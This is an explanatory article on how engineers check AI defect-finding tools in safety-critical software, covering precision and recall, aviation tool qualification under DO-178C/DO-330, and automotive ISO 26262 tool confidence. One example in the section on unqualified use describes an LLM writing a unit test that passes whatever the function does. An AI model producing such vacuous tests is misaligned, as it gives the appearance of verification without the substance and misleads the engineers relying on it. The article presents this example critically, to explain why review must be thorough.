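# Human review of AI-reported defects in safety-critical software

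## AI defect finders and the two kinds of mistake they make

An AI defect finder is a tool that uses machine learning, usually a large language model (LLM), to report suspected defects in source code, requirements or other engineering documents. Engineers now use these tools on safety-critical software, meaning programs in aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial controllers whose failure can injure people or do major damage. According to *Culture Clashes* (2026), an analysis of possible uses of LLMs in this kind of engineering, the models have improved enough to be attractive for almost every task but remain prone to errors. So before anyone changes flight software because a tool reported a defect, someone has to decide whether a person must check the report, and how thoroughly.

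An AI defect finder can report a defect that does not exist or miss one that does. Checking its reports can catch the false ones but not the defects it missed, and this difference causes most of the difficulty in setting up a sensible check.

### What makes software safety-critical

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) classifies software as safety-critical if it does any of the following: causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage after a hazardous event, or detects and corrects a potentially hazardous state. The engineer must be able to trace the classification to a hazard analysis, the study that identifies what could cause harm and what would reduce it.

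Code that shuts down an overheating motor counts as safety-critical, even if software didn't cause the overheating. A defect in that code can stay in a product for years without causing symptoms, because the code does nothing until the motor overheats.

Each sector also grades its software by how bad a failure would be, because a plain yes or no is too coarse for deciding how much checking to do. Such a grade is generally called an integrity level, and it determines how rigorous development and checking must be. For cars, for example, the standard ISO 26262 defines four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). According to The Robot Report, they run from A for the lowest degree of hazard to D for the highest.

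### Static analysers, human reviewers and AI tools

A conventional static analyser examines code without running it and warns where the code matches a known pattern of error, such as a possible division by zero. NASA's *SWE-135* requires project managers to use such tools during development and testing. Because these analysers are rule-based, they find only what somebody has programmed them to find. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), a study at Airbnb, gives examples of defects they miss, including those that depend on who has permission to do what, or on how components interact across services. Arm's *Empowering engineers with AI enabled security code review* adds subtle logic flaws, which a reader can recognise only by knowing how the code is meant to behave.

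Analysers also raise many false alarms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names as a main reason developers ignore or abandon the tools. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues collected 433 alarms from the in-house analyser of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of these, 328 were false, and developers needed 10 to 20 minutes on average to inspect each alarm.

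Fagan's 1976 paper on inspections at IBM made human code review a formal discipline, describing a staged process that could take up to three percent of a project's effort. Many teams now use a lighter process, in which a colleague reads each change before it is merged. The evidence that this lighter review finds serious defects is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird, who found that review comments are mostly about style, small improvements and questions of intent, and Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft do not catch deep logic errors. The paper argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, so it is not neutral, but the studies it cites predate that argument. Human reviewers do contribute in other ways. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they asked about design intent and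 pointed colleagues to existing project material more often than AI reviewers did.

An AI defect finder is a program that can get through more text than any human reviewer and, like a reviewer, can relate code to a description of what the code is for. NVIDIA has built one for the requirements of DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) explain that NVIDIA built it because its documents form tens of millions of pairs that should be compared, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days by hand. The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete and consistent. It edits nothing, and a person decides what to do about each result.

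AI tools find defects that older methods missed. In KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, the lead developer of cURL, a data-transfer program used in cars and medical devices, said AI had flagged more than 100 bugs in its code after people and conventional analysers had already checked it. One system reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in open-source projects in two months, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*.

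Unlike a conventional analyser, an LLM-based tool may give different output on the same input. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in AI agents, ran a two-stage tool three times. The conventional stage produced the same 340 candidates each time. The LLM stage then filtered these to 74, 73 and 70, of which 68, 64 and 60 were real defects. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found more variation when AI agents searched 20 open-source repositories for bugs. Of the two models that were run repeatedly, one repeated only 57% of its findings from one run to another, and the other 63%. If an engineer fixes a defect and the tool no longer reports it when rerun, that is therefore poor evidence that the fix worked, since about two in five findings in *PROBE* disappeared between runs with no change to the code.

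### The life of a finding

A finding is a suspected defect that the tool has reported and nobody has yet confirmed. For example, the tool might report that a brake controller divides by wheel speed, and that wheel speed can be zero. The report gives the fault's location in the code and a description of it, perhaps with a severity and a suggested fix.

An engineer then checks the finding. It is a false alarm if an earlier function already rejects a speed of zero, but a test that crashes the controller with the speed set to zero would confirm it. The engineer records a disposition, which is the decision to confirm, dismiss or defer the finding, with reasons. At Tencent, developers had to write down why they considered an alarm false. A different reviewer then re-examined the code and the alarm, and cases that neither could settle went to more senior reviewers.

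A confirmed finding goes into a problem report, the controlled record from which any change must start. A finding that is only suspected may get one too. In aviation, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a problem report four states. A report is "recorded" when someone has documented the problem, "classified" when someone has categorized it, "resolved" when the correction or mitigation has passed verification, and "closed" only after a formal review confirms that the resolution works.

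Between the problem report and the release, developers fix the defect under change control, which is the set of rules for requesting, assessing, approving, verifying and recording changes. These rules guard against careless repairs of correctly reported defects. They also cover changes to tools, so somebody must assess a new model inside the defect finder. Projects with no safety regulator work in a similar way. For example, the open-source project storaged (2026) put its fixes for AI-found issues through its usual process, with a review by another developer.

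"Acting on a finding" can therefore mean several things, and a mistake does much more harm in some cases than in others. Opening a problem report takes little effort and is easy to undo. Changing the code is riskier, because a "repair" to a working brake controller may introduce a defect where there was none. The developer may also hold a release, as the FAA's guidance recommends for a significant problem whose safety effect the applicant cannot show to be acceptable. If the product has already shipped, the manufacturer may have to correct it in the field. Dismissing the finding is also an action, and it can do harm even though it seems the mildest, because people stop looking for a real defect that the tool had caught.

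### False alarms and missed defects

A false alarm, or false positive, is a finding that is not a real defect. A missed defect, or false negative, is a real defect that the tool did not report. Two ratios describe how often a tool makes each mistake, and Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, define them for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the usual way:

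- Precision = real defects reported ÷ all findings
- Recall = real defects reported ÷ all real defects present

Take a program with 100 defects. The tool reports 150 findings, of which 60 are real.

| | Real defect | No defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reports it | 60 | 90 (false alarms) |
| Tool does not report it | 40 (missed defects) | – |

Precision is 60 ÷ 150, or 40%. Recall is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%.

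If a perfect reviewer checks all 150 findings at Tencent's pace, the review takes 25 to 50 hours, including 15 to 30 spent on false alarms. The reviewer dismisses the 90 false alarms and confirms the 60 real defects, but the other 40 defects remain in the program, undetected. Recall therefore stays at 60%. An imperfect reviewer can only lower it. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 6 of the 60 real defects, only 54% of the program's defects reach a problem report.

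### What checking the findings cannot reveal

Reviewers in this example also can't tell from the review how many defects the tool missed. Suppose a different program has 1,000 defects, and the tool again reports 150 findings, 60 of them real. Recall is now 6%, but the review takes the same time and produces the same dispositions and the same precision of 40%. The review records of the two programs would be indistinguishable, although the tool missed 40 defects in the first and 940 in the second.

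Reviewers can measure precision by judging whether each finding is correct, but measuring recall also requires the total number of defects, which nobody knows for a real product. NIST calls complete knowledge of a program's defects "ground truth", and Delaitre and colleagues state that production software has none.

PROBE comes closest to showing the problem at scale. Paina and colleagues took the 20 repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They had ten AI models search the old code. A panel of AI judges, which the researchers checked against human grading, accepted about 85% of a sample of the findings as real bugs, but the best configuration found only 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. A team reviewing the findings would have seen that the tool was usually right, but not that it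 had missed about four in five of those bugs.

The repositories were in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and a manual audit rejected 12 of 100 reference bugs, so the exact percentage should not be applied to a brake controller written in C. The gap between precision and recall matters more, and another result from the experiment shows it more clearly. When the researchers gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna each whole repository with one simple prompt, it returned 65 findings in total. About 32% matched a bug on the maintainers' list, but recall was 0.9%. When they split the code into small groups of files and searched each separately, the match rate fell to 7% while recall rose to 7.6%. Anyone who compared the two set-ups by checking their findings would probably have chosen the first, which missed over 99% of the bugs on the list.

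The agents also miss some kinds of defects more than others. Missing branches for a supported kind of input accounted for 18% of the maintainers' fixes but under 8% of the agents' findings. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment made up 10.8% of the fixes and 4.7% of the findings, which is a concern for software that runs inside a machine, where the environment is sensors and actuators. Using a different AI model may not help much, because if nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had all missed a bug, another model had about a 5% chance of finding it.

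Reviewing a tool's findings protects an organisation against acting on false reports, but not against believing that code is sound because the tool reported nothing about it. People slip into that belief easily because of what psychologists call automation bias. Only verification that does not start from the tool's output can guard against it, such as tests derived from the requirements, or independent review by someone who did not produce the work and does not start from another reviewer's verdict. A reviewer working down the tool's list may notice a defect in the next function by chance, but is not systematically checking the code the tool did not flag.

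Makers of sound static analysers, such as Astrée and Frama-C, design them so that every result about a place in the code is correct, including a result that a given class of error cannot occur there. The absence of a warning from such a tool is therefore evidence that the code is free of that class of error. NIST tested this by checking whether the tool had warned about every place with a known bug. When an LLM reports nothing about a function, that is not a result showing that the function is free of errors.

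Di Miscio and Saracino accept this limit for the DriveOS tool, which nobody may use as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. They also tune it for high recall and tolerate more false alarms, on the principle that "Nuisance is cheaper than silence." That seems right for a single finding, but false alarms add up. NASA's *R016*, a handbook entry on the risks of static analysis, warns that too many findings can lead developers to ignore the results, and the extra recall is then worth very little.

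### Evidence about the tool itself

To learn how much a tool misses, an organisation has to test it. Tool validation means showing, through documented tests, that a tool is fit for its intended use in a particular organisation. NASA's nearest term is "accredit", which means officially accepting a tool for a specific purpose. A validation might include running the tool on old versions of the organisation's own code, where the testers already know some of the defects.

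Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested models on Airbnb's past vulnerabilities. The best model caught 57% when reviewing the 40 code changes that had introduced them. On 49 snapshots of the repository taken just before a fix, a different model did best, with 69%. With so few cases, the uncertainty is wide (42% to 72% for the code changes, 56% to 81% for the snapshots). Both figures are far above PROBE's 20.8%, which came from a broader search for bugs of every kind, so recall measured in one use may not hold in another. Airbnb could run the test only because outside researchers, penetration testers and its own engineers had already found those vulnerabilities.

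Tool qualification is formal evidence that people can trust a tool for a stated use without checking its output another way. An organisation that cancels a manual code review because the AI tool reported nothing is trusting the tool in this way, whether or not it has that evidence.

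## Aviation's choice between verifying the output and qualifying the tool

In civil aviation, a developer who wants to replace a required code review with an AI tool's reading of the code must first qualify the tool. This follows from section 12.2 of DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the standard that US and European authorities accept as a way to show that aircraft software meets their safety rules. DO-178C lists objectives, for example that source code conforms to the project's coding standard. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, must provide evidence for every objective that applies. When the authority accepts the evidence, the applicant gets "certification credit" for that objective. A companion document, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), explains how to qualify a tool.

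### When a tool needs qualification

An applicant has to qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process required by DO-178C, unless someone verifies the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) breaks this rule into cases:

- If the applicant does not use the tool to show compliance with an objective, it needs no qualification.
- If the tool could introduce an error into the software, it needs no qualification as long as someone verifies what it produces independently of the tool.
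- If the tool cannot introduce an error but could fail to detect one, it needs no qualification as long as someone independently verifies its output, "including confirmation of the activity the tool is eliminating, reducing, or automating".
- In all other cases the applicant must qualify it.

The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the two bodies that publish the standard. Its papers are not official policy of either body or of any regulator, so an applicant can't rely on this paper as an authority. The paper is still useful because its condition about confirming the activity settles what "verifying the output" means for a tool that only looks for defects.

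### Why reading the findings is not enough

Aerospace projects typically use an unqualified compiler, because testing the finished software also tests the compiler's output, including any errors the compiler introduced. But when a defect finder misses a defect, nothing in its output shows the omission.

Suppose the software for a fuel pump has 300 functions, and the required review compares each one with its low-level requirements, the detailed statements of what the code must do. The applicant replaces the review with an AI defect finder, which reports 12 findings in 10 functions. Engineers check all 12 carefully. They have looked at parts of 10 functions, but the applicant needs to claim that all 300 comply. For the other 290, the only evidence is that the tool reported nothing. To verify that result, someone has to compare those 290 functions with their requirements, which is the review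 the tool was meant to replace.

Verification can therefore save work when a tool generates something, since checking a result is often quicker than producing it. Verifying a detector's output takes as much work as the original job. An applicant might try to reduce that work by re-reviewing only 30 of the 290 functions. This would be worth doing as a way to estimate how often the tool misses defects, but the estimate is evidence about the tool and belongs in a qualification argument. Nobody would have reviewed the other 260 functions.

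DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. According to *DO-330/ED-215*, Pothon's (2013) guide to the standard, the applicant has to consider whether the qualified tool covers every objective that applies to the output, how the applicant has configured it, whether one error could affect both tools, and whether one could interfere with the other. A qualified coding-standard checker can satisfy the objective on coding standards, but it can't confirm that the code meets the requirements. A second language model would itself be unqualified and, as the experiment by Paina and colleagues suggests, might well miss the same defects.

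### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level D, where the effect would be minor. The software level and the possible effect of a tool error together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The tool vendor Rapita Systems gives the full scheme:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
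|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the output is part of the airborne software, and the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and its use justifies eliminating or reducing other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 1 covers code generators and would cover an AI tool whose fixes went into the software without verification. A tool that only reports defects falls under criterion 2 or 3.

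Whether criterion 2 or criterion 3 applies depends on what the applicant claims, so the same tool can fall under either. Under criterion 3, the applicant claims credit only for objectives about the item the tool examined, while a criterion 2 claim also covers other objectives. Pothon explains that criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C requires several verification "filters", so that one can catch what another misses. A criterion 2 claim amounts to removing a filter on the grounds that the tool is thorough enough to make it unnecessary.

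### One defect finder in three uses

An LLM-based tool might read C code alongside its low-level requirements and list suspected defects without editing anything. Its qualification level depends on what the applicant stops doing once the tool is in use.

When the tool is an extra check beside a complete manual review, engineers still review all 300 functions themselves and consider the tool's findings as well. The manual review supplies the evidence for the objectives, so the tool needs no qualification even at level A. This exemption no longer applies if the review procedure lets engineers skim functions for which the tool reported nothing, because the tool has then reduced a required process. The manual review can also become less thorough without any change to the procedure, when reviewers read the code less carefully because they know the tool has been through it. The simplest protection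 is for reviewers to finish their own review before they see the findings.

If the tool replaces the required code review, it automates a verification process, and the applicant claims credit only for the objectives of that review. This is criterion 3, so the tool needs TQL-5 at every software level. The same level applies to a tool that reviews flight control software and to one that reviews software whose failure would be a nuisance. The reasoning is that the other checks, above all testing against the requirements, are still in place. The applicant could also make a smaller claim, using the tool only to check compliance with the coding standard and leaving people to compare the code with the requirements.

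**A replacement that also justifies dropping another activity.** Suppose the applicant now argues that the tool would have reported any division by zero, and so cancels the tests that feed abnormal values into the code. Criterion 2 applies because the applicant is using the tool's result to justify skipping tests that the tool did not run. The tool needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B, and TQL-5 at levels C and D. TQL-5 therefore lets a level C project drop two activities but a level A project only one.

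### What TQL-5 and TQL-4 demand

TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes TQL-5 as a full black-box approach. The applicant needs no evidence about how the vendor built the tool. This is a considerable advantage for an LLM, because hardly any applicant could obtain such evidence.

The tool's user does most of the work at TQL-5. The applicant first states the need for qualification, the level and the credit claimed in its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which explains to the authority how the applicant will comply. The applicant then writes Tool Operational Requirements, which describe what the project needs the tool to do. It installs the tool in the environment where engineers will use it and tests whether the tool meets those requirements under normal conditions.

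DO-330 adds validation to this, which Pothon describes as a review of whether the operational requirements are complete and relevant for the credit claimed, followed by tests of whether the tool meets all the needs of the process, including unwritten ones. The applicant must also identify and archive the tool's configuration items, have quality assurance confirm that the work followed the plans, and analyse the tool's known problems for their effect on the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this last analysis may be difficult without data from the vendor. DO-330 still requires it because a known limitation may reduce the credit that the applicant can claim.

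TQL-4 also requires information about the tool's internals. The operational requirements may leave out functions the user doesn't need, but at TQL-4 a further set of Tool Requirements must describe every function the tool has. This level also requires more detail about the tool's architecture, and someone must verify that the tool complies with the Tool Requirements.

An applicant who lacks this information has several options. DO-330 allows the applicant to supplement a commercial vendor's data. The applicant can also qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit, which in the example means restoring the abnormal-value tests. A slower option is to use the tool at TQL-5 and record its service history. If that history shows that a later verification activity never detected any errors, the applicant may propose dropping the activity and raising the tool to TQL-4.

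The service history is attractive for an AI tool because it uses later activities to look for defects the tool missed. But a later activity may find nothing because it is poor at finding defects. An applicant would do well to show that the activity could have found some, for instance by testing it with planted defects.

### Where EASA and the FAA stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies much the same logic to AI. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) proposed that each aviation domain use a risk-based filter to decide whether an AI-based tool needs qualification. Tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified" may not need it. An organisation that relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

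This is a statement of approach in a discussion paper and does not bind anyone. It also does not define full verification for a detector. The forum's condition about confirming the activity rules out the interpretation that engineers need only read every finding, and the stricter interpretation is safer for a manufacturer to plan for. EASA warns in the same paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

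EASA's more detailed guidance on AI has mostly concerned AI in aircraft and air traffic systems. In June EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, for comment until 12 August. The announcement lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation among the additions, and does not mention development tools. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, the draft covers LLMs and allows off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. Those limits are for AI with an operational role, so an applicant should not assume they apply to a defect finder. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows AI-based tools as a separate workstream for 2024 to 2027, alongside Issue 03 and the rulemaking on AI trustworthiness. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the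 Cockpit* that EASA published its first AI rulemaking proposal in November 2025 and by September 2026 was moving toward requirements for individual domains.

The FAA appears to have no separate policy on AI tools that applicants use. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. Its notice on generative AI, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), applied only to FAA employees and contractors and had a cancellation date in March 2026.

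The general principles in the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance are to work within existing aviation safety requirements and to treat AI as a tool, not a human. For a defect finder, the existing requirements are DO-178C and DO-330. Counting an AI agent as the independent reviewer would be hard to reconcile with the second principle. However, the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that traditional design assurance is not enough to assure the safety of learning systems, so an applicant seeking credit for an LLM should expect questions that DO-330 does not cover. It makes sense to agree the proposed use and level with the authority before building a project around them.

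The aviation industry's forthcoming standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, will not fill the gap. SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, describes guidelines for machine learning built into aircraft and air traffic systems. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and in aircraft it goes no higher than level C. A tool that reads source code on an engineer's computer is outside that scope. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, later gave the planned date as the end of 2026.

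### Could a language model meet DO-330?

Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres works for Astra Labs, a company that sells a way of using LLMs without qualifying them, and the slides give no detailed argument. The claim is convincing for TQL-4, because nobody can write requirements for every function of a general-purpose model, let alone verify that the model complies with them. It is less clear whether the claim holds for TQL-5, where the applicant can treat the model as a black box.

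The operational requirements are the hardest part. "Find the defects in this code" does not work as a requirement because nobody knows how many defects there are, so no test can show that the tool has met it. A team can test "Report every division whose divisor can be zero, in C functions of up to 500 lines" by using old defects and planted ones. But a requirement this narrow justifies credit only for that check. The review that the tool is supposed to replace checks whether code complies with its low-level requirements, and code can fail to comply in many other ways. An applicant who tests only for division by zero but claims credit for the whole review should fail the validation step, which compares the requirements with the credit claimed.

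According to Pothon, the committee wanted assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual processes they replace. To show this, an applicant would have to measure what share of defects the tool and its own reviewers each catch in the same code. The recall that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured at Airbnb seems low for safety-critical work, but an applicant may not know how its reviewers compare. The research on everyday code review suggests that their recall could be low too, although a DO-178C review, in which engineers compare code with written requirements, should find more than a quick look before a merge.

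Repeatability is easier to achieve than the varying results of today's tools suggest. The Air Current notes in a glossary that a "frozen" machine-learning model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. An applicant could get close to this by running its own copy of a model with fixed settings. A test result from Monday would then still hold on Friday, but it wouldn't show that the tool works on slightly different code. A deterministic model can find a defect in one function and miss it in another that differs only in its variable names. It also misses the same defects every time, whereas repeated runs of a varying model can find new ones. A team that prefers several runs could define the tool as, say, five runs with pooled findings, and test that whole procedure.

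The tool's configuration also has to stay fixed. An applicant can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the tool's version, data, operational requirements and environment are unchanged. For an LLM-based tool, "version" has to include the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the program that selects which files the model sees. Seres warns that a model loses track of key information when it receives everything in one giant context, so changing the file selection could change what the tool finds even if the model stays the same.

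A hosted model that the provider can update without notice is therefore a poor candidate for qualification. Keeping records helps, and the US Defense Department now requires software teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But even with a record, a team can't rerun a test on a version the provider has withdrawn. An applicant needs a copy it controls, or a contract that keeps the version available for as long as the project needs it.

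A frozen model with a narrow task, such as checking part of a coding standard, might therefore reach TQL-5. But conventional analysers already do many such tasks and are easier to qualify. An LLM is attractive because it can detect when code does not do what it should, but that is the ability for which an applicant would struggle most to write a testable requirement.

### Using a language model without qualification

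For now, the practical course is to leave the model unqualified and arrange the work so that no credit depends on it. Seres proposes this for projects under DO-178C and the European space standards (ECSS). Teams would trace everything an AI tool generates, track whether someone has reviewed each piece of AI advice, and declare the use of LLMs in the software product assurance plan. They would also select and verify the project data the model receives for each task. Seres argues that continuous checking of engineering data offsets the cost of the extra reviews, but gives no figures.

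One of the examples shows how thorough those reviews must be. An engineer asks an LLM to write a unit test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated code looks like a test, but it only compares the results of two calls to the same function, so it passes whatever the function does. A reviewer who glances at the code and sees the test pass will approve it unless they ask where the expected temperature came from.

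This kind of tracking suits generated tests and requirements, because a reviewer can examine everything the tool produced. With a defect finder, the log would cover only the 12 findings, and engineers would still have to review the fuel pump's other 290 functions by hand.

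## Tool confidence in cars and industrial systems

A carmaker can use an AI defect finder on software of the highest integrity level, ASIL D, without qualifying the tool if it can argue that the rest of its process will very probably catch the tool's mistakes. This rule is in clause 11 of ISO 26262-8, the part of the automotive safety standard on supporting processes. In aviation, an applicant who wants credit for a tool's work has to either verify the tool's output or qualify the tool. A carmaker instead estimates how likely its own process is to catch an error. That gives engineers more freedom, but it makes it easier to exempt a tool on weak grounds.

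### How clause 11 classifies a tool

The company classifies each use of a tool separately, giving it two ratings.

**Tool impact (TI)** depends on whether a tool failure can inject a safety-related fault into the product or lead people to overlook one that is already there, as Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch explain in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*. If it can do neither, the rating is TI1; otherwise it is TI2. An AI defect finder used on safety-related work is always TI2, even if it can't edit anything, because it can miss defects.

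**Tool error detection (TD)** expresses how confident the company is that it will prevent or detect a tool malfunction. Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* uses TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else. The safeguards may be inside the tool or in later activities such as reviews and tests.

The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
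|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while one at TCL2 or TCL3 does. TCL1 is neither the best grade nor the worst, though its name can suggest either. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* criticises vendors who advertise that a product has "achieved" a level, since the level describes how a project uses the tool. According to Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications*, TCL1 means that engineers should not trust the tool and must check what it produces. Validas sells tool qualification, but this is a fair reading of the table, because a TI2 tool reaches TCL1 only when something else catches its errors.

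The definitions of TD1 to TD3 contain no percentages. Siemens calls the rating subjective and thinks a vendor would find it hard to claim TD1 without substantial evidence. A company can make the judgement less arbitrary by rating each kind of tool failure separately, as Wildmoser and colleagues do. They find possible failures by applying guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to the tool's output. For a list of findings, "too many" means false alarms, "too few" means missed defects, and "wrong" might mean a real defect with a misleading description. Checking the findings can catch false alarms and misleading descriptions, but not missed defects. A single rating for the whole tool would hide this difference, so the TD should be based on the failure that is hardest to detect.

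ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, gives an example that predates LLMs. A static analyser looks for a specified class of error, such as reading past the end of an array, and might miss one. The project has no other measure against such errors, and its tests do not focus on them. ZVEI rates the analyser TI2 and TD3, which gives it TCL3, so it needs qualification.

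### The four ways to qualify a tool

ISO 26262 offers four methods for qualifying a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. How strongly it recommends each one depends on the ASIL. For TCL3, the 2018 edition has these recommendations:

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
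| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

The standard is more lenient at TCL2. It highly recommends confidence from use and evaluation of the development process up to ASIL C, and validation for ASIL D. Siemens notes that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends developing TCL2 tools to a safety standard.

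Most of these methods are poorly suited to language models. To claim confidence from use, a company has to show that it has already used the tool for the same purpose in comparable conditions, and switching to a new model makes much of that record irrelevant. To evaluate the development process, the company needs to see how the supplier built the model, which few suppliers would allow. Development to a safety standard is even harder, because a general-purpose model learns its behaviour from data and nobody specifies that behaviour in advance.

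That leaves validation, which requires the company to provide evidence that the tool errors it has identified either do not occur or will be detected. No test can show that an LLM never misses a defect. A company could perhaps validate an LLM for one narrow class of defect, much as an aviation applicant might at TQL-5, but not for "finding what is wrong with these requirements". The company using the tool also remains responsible for the result. *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, from itemis, points out that a vendor's qualification kit cannot replace an assessment of the company's own process.

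Companies therefore have a strong incentive to argue for TD1. If the argument fails, they probably can't qualify the tool for the broad use they intended.

### NVIDIA's case for TCL1

Di Miscio and Saracino's classification of the requirements reviewer for DriveOS is a useful test case because they apply clause 11 to an actual LLM tool and explain their reasoning. They rate the tool TI2 and TD1, and so expect it to be assessed as TCL1, but they do not report an assessor's verdict.

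They divide the tool's processing into eight phases. Five are deterministic, such as fetching requirements and storing results. Two are hybrid, and an LLM dominates only one, the analysis itself. They then identify four risks:

| Risk | Where it arises | Possible consequence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed input | Fetching the requirements | Corrupted requirements, wasted resources | The user and the input tool prevent it; the reviewer tool detects it |
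| Malformed output | Storing the results | The user has to abort the review | The user and the database interface prevent it; the database tool detects it |
| False alarms | LLM analysis | An engineer misinterprets a finding, with rework and a potential safety impact | Mitigation in the tool, workflow guardrails, detection in later activities |
| Missed defects | LLM analysis | The defect comes to light late, with rework and a safety impact | Mitigation in the tool, workflow guardrails, detection in later activities |

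This breakdown deals well with the two data-handling risks. A program can check that a file has the right format, and an engineer can repeat an aborted review. The two LLM risks are harder to handle. The table gives the same defence for both, even though an engineer sees a false alarm but not a missed defect.

The classification depends on two limits: the tool edits nothing, and its findings can only supplement other evidence that the requirements are adequate. Di Miscio and Saracino propose a safety argument in which human review validated the requirements and the tool's analysis supplemented that review.

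Although they put recall before precision, they try to reduce false alarms through model selection, prompt tuning and voting among several models. They accept the remaining false alarms because an extra review takes little effort if it repeats an earlier one, and is useful if nobody has reviewed the item yet. Voting needs care because requiring a majority can lower recall by discarding a real defect that only one model detected.

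### Whether the argument for TD1 holds

The argument is sound if engineers read every requirement as carefully as they would without the tool. It gets weaker as they come to rely on the tool, and the paperwork may not show this reliance.

Suppose a specification contains 1,000 requirements, 50 of them defective, and that reviewers working alone find 70% of the defects. The tool finds 30 of the 50, and the reviewers correctly confirm all 30. What happens to the other 20 depends on how they treat the requirements without a finding:

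| Way of working | Defects left after review |
|---|---|
| No tool, reviewers read everything | 15 |
| Tool, and reviewers read the rest as carefully as before | 6 |
| Tool, and reviewers catch only 25% of what it missed | 15 |
| Tool, and reviewers skip the rest | 20 |

If reviewers read the whole specification, the tool more than halves the number of remaining defects. If they look only at the tool's findings, the specification ends up worse than it would have been without the tool. The benefit disappears once the share of the tool's misses that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 25%. The second row is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers find the tool's misses as easily as any other defect. If some defects are hard for both people and models to find, more than six will remain.

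Once reviewers stop reading the requirements that the tool did not flag, only later activities can catch what it missed, and how well they do so depends on the defect. If one requirement makes the software cut motor torque within 50 milliseconds of a fault and another makes it wait 100 milliseconds to confirm the fault, an integration test will probably expose the conflict, so a company could argue for TD2. But if the specification omits what should happen when two sensors disagree, there may be no test for that case, because engineers derive their tests from the requirements. The software will then pass every test they do run, so TD3 is more accurate for this kind of defect. A rating of TD2 or TD3 moves the tool to TCL2 or TCL3, so it needs qualification even though the tool itself has not changed.

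ZVEI warns that changes to a process can invalidate the argument for a tool's classification. Its example is the removal of a redundant tool from a tool chain, which somebody would normally document. The process also changes when reviewers gradually start skimming, but that leaves no such record. Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias among their concerns, along with complacency caused by false negatives. They require that the tool never be the sole evidence, but this does not prevent either problem, because a reviewer can sign off a requirement after a glance and the company will still have human review on record as its main evidence.

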